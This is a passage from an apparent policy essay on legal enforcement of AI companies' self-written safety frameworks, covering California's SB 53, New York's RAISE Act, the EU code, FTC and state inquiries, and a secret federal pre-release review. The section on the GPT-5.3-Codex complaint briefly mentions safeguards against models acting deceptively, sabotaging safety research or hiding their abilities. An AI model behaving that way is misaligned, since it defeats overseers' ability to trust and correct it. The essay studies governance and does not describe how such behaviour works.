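Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and approved amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it more closely with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. It also gives them 72 hours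 to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will be able to write more detailed rules.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that sign; safety chapter for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Same thresholds as California |
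| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, as a commitment under the code | Yes |
| How it may change the framework | Publish the new version and reasons within 30 days | Record the reasons and inform the AI Office within five business days | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
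| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for some safety staff | The EU's general whistleblower law | None in the act itself |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No, begins 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Dearer breaches, vaguer promises

A law that enforces companies' self-written promises makes breaking them more expensive, but also makes it more expensive to have written them clearly. In the earlier example, keeping a promise to delay a model cost the company 300. Breaking it had an expected cost of 150, because outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering the breach and the company would then lose 500. If a new law raises that loss to 1,200, the expected cost of a breach rises to 360, so a company that can't change its promise now keeps it.

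But the company also chooses how to word the promise before the model fails its test. Suppose that vague wording cuts the chance that anyone could prove a breach from 30% to 5%. Under the new law, breaching the vague promise would cost the company 60, while keeping the precise one would cost 300. Vague wording therefore saves the company 240 under the law, compared with 125 without it. Even if the company could escape the precise promise by revising it at a cost of 200, vague wording would still save it 140.

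SB 53's fines are too small to have this much effect by themselves. An official finding that a company broke a safety law might do much more damage than the fine, by alarming customers and giving investors grounds to sue.

Companies can also protect themselves by writing two documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. If only the first document counts as the framework the law requires, a company can word it cautiously and leave its ambitious promises in the other, where breaking them has fewer legal consequences. The company still could not safely lie about the second document, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

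### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was over wording. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The safeguards were supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

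OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown this autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. The company also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

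Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, in any case, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have settled the matter.

The case shows that the law gives outsiders grounds for a complaint. Before 2026 the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy, and OpenAI might not have explained its reading of the rule so carefully. But OpenAI's main defence was that the rule was ambiguous. If that defence succeeds, other companies will learn that an unclear promise is safer than a clear one. A court might still reject it, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

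One dispute cannot show whether SB 53 is making promises vaguer. OpenAI's vague phrase "sufficiently minimized" and Google DeepMind's condition about rivals both date from before the law passed. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic gave reasons other than the law. Nobody seems to have systematically compared how precise the frameworks were before and after the law.

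Regulators could reduce companies' incentive to be vague by requiring detail. The EU code and New York's law both do this to some extent. California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats as one of the main choices in carrying out SB 53. The report supports letting companies design their own practices while the government verifies their claims. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

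### Promises as advertising

Consumer protection law is another way to enforce a pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, including about promises it made voluntarily. It has applied this power to privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves and can rewrite. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of renting out customers' details after promising not to, then changing its policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. The company settled. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier FTC order about its privacy practices.

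BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points to FTC cases against companies, such as DoNotPay, that made unsupported claims about their AI products. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

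The FTC could learn from the inquiry whether companies kept their promises, because it can subpoena internal records that outside reviewers never see. To win a deception case, however, the agency would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That is easier for a promise about personal data than for one about biological weapons, which few customers consider when they subscribe to a chatbot.

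States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, partly under its law against deceptive trade practices, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). A thousand violations could bring a penalty of $10 million, ten times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of ignoring safety warnings and endangering children, so the case is mostly about ChatGPT's users rather than safety frameworks. In August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). State officials can therefore press a company about an incident that SB 53 does not cover.

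### A federal arrangement that nobody can read

The federal government has mostly preferred cooperation to regulation. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but companies may doubt how long the state laws will last. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

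In June 2026 another order called for a voluntary system under which developers could let the government examine their most powerful models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the details at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish them.

According to Nolan, a company can submit a model for up to 30 days before its release. The arrangement reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies review the model, and the company's own staff may have limited access to it during that time. Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

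Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether companies are keeping their promises. If a company releases a model without a review, it may have broken its promise, the model may have been exempt, or the terms may have changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, had nearly the opposite concern, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

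Both criticisms could be right, because a company may obey an unpublished voluntary rule for fear of what the government might do otherwise. On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls in response to concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs. A company that had seen this happen to a competitor might hesitate to refuse a review. Its cooperation would be weak evidence that it keeps promises the government doesn't care about.

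### More legal pressure than the older codes faced?

AI companies face more legal pressure to keep their promises than the chemical companies in Responsible Care did, but those chemical companies faced more regulation of the dangers themselves. They needed permits to pollute, had to report toxic releases every year and could expect inspections. No American law requires an AI company to get a licence before training a dangerous model, and the reports on internal risks that AI companies send to California are summaries they write themselves.

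AI pledges face more pressure from existing law and the threat of new law than Climate Challenge did. No federal law limited utilities' carbon dioxide emissions, and the Department of Energy could not penalise a company that missed its target. New limits on carbon dioxide also became much less likely when Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, four months before the first utilities signed.

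AI companies still lack the heavy surveillance that Short and Toffel found important. The EU's AI Office comes closest to providing it, since it can demand documents and evaluate models itself, but it has had the power to fine developers for only four months. So far, no regulator seems to have fined a frontier AI company for breaking its own safety framework.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published by December 2024, before any of these laws applied to frontier models, so their results describe voluntary behaviour under the threat of law. A researcher who repeated the scoring in 2027 and found higher scores would have to work out how much of the improvement came from companies publishing what California, New York and the EU now require.
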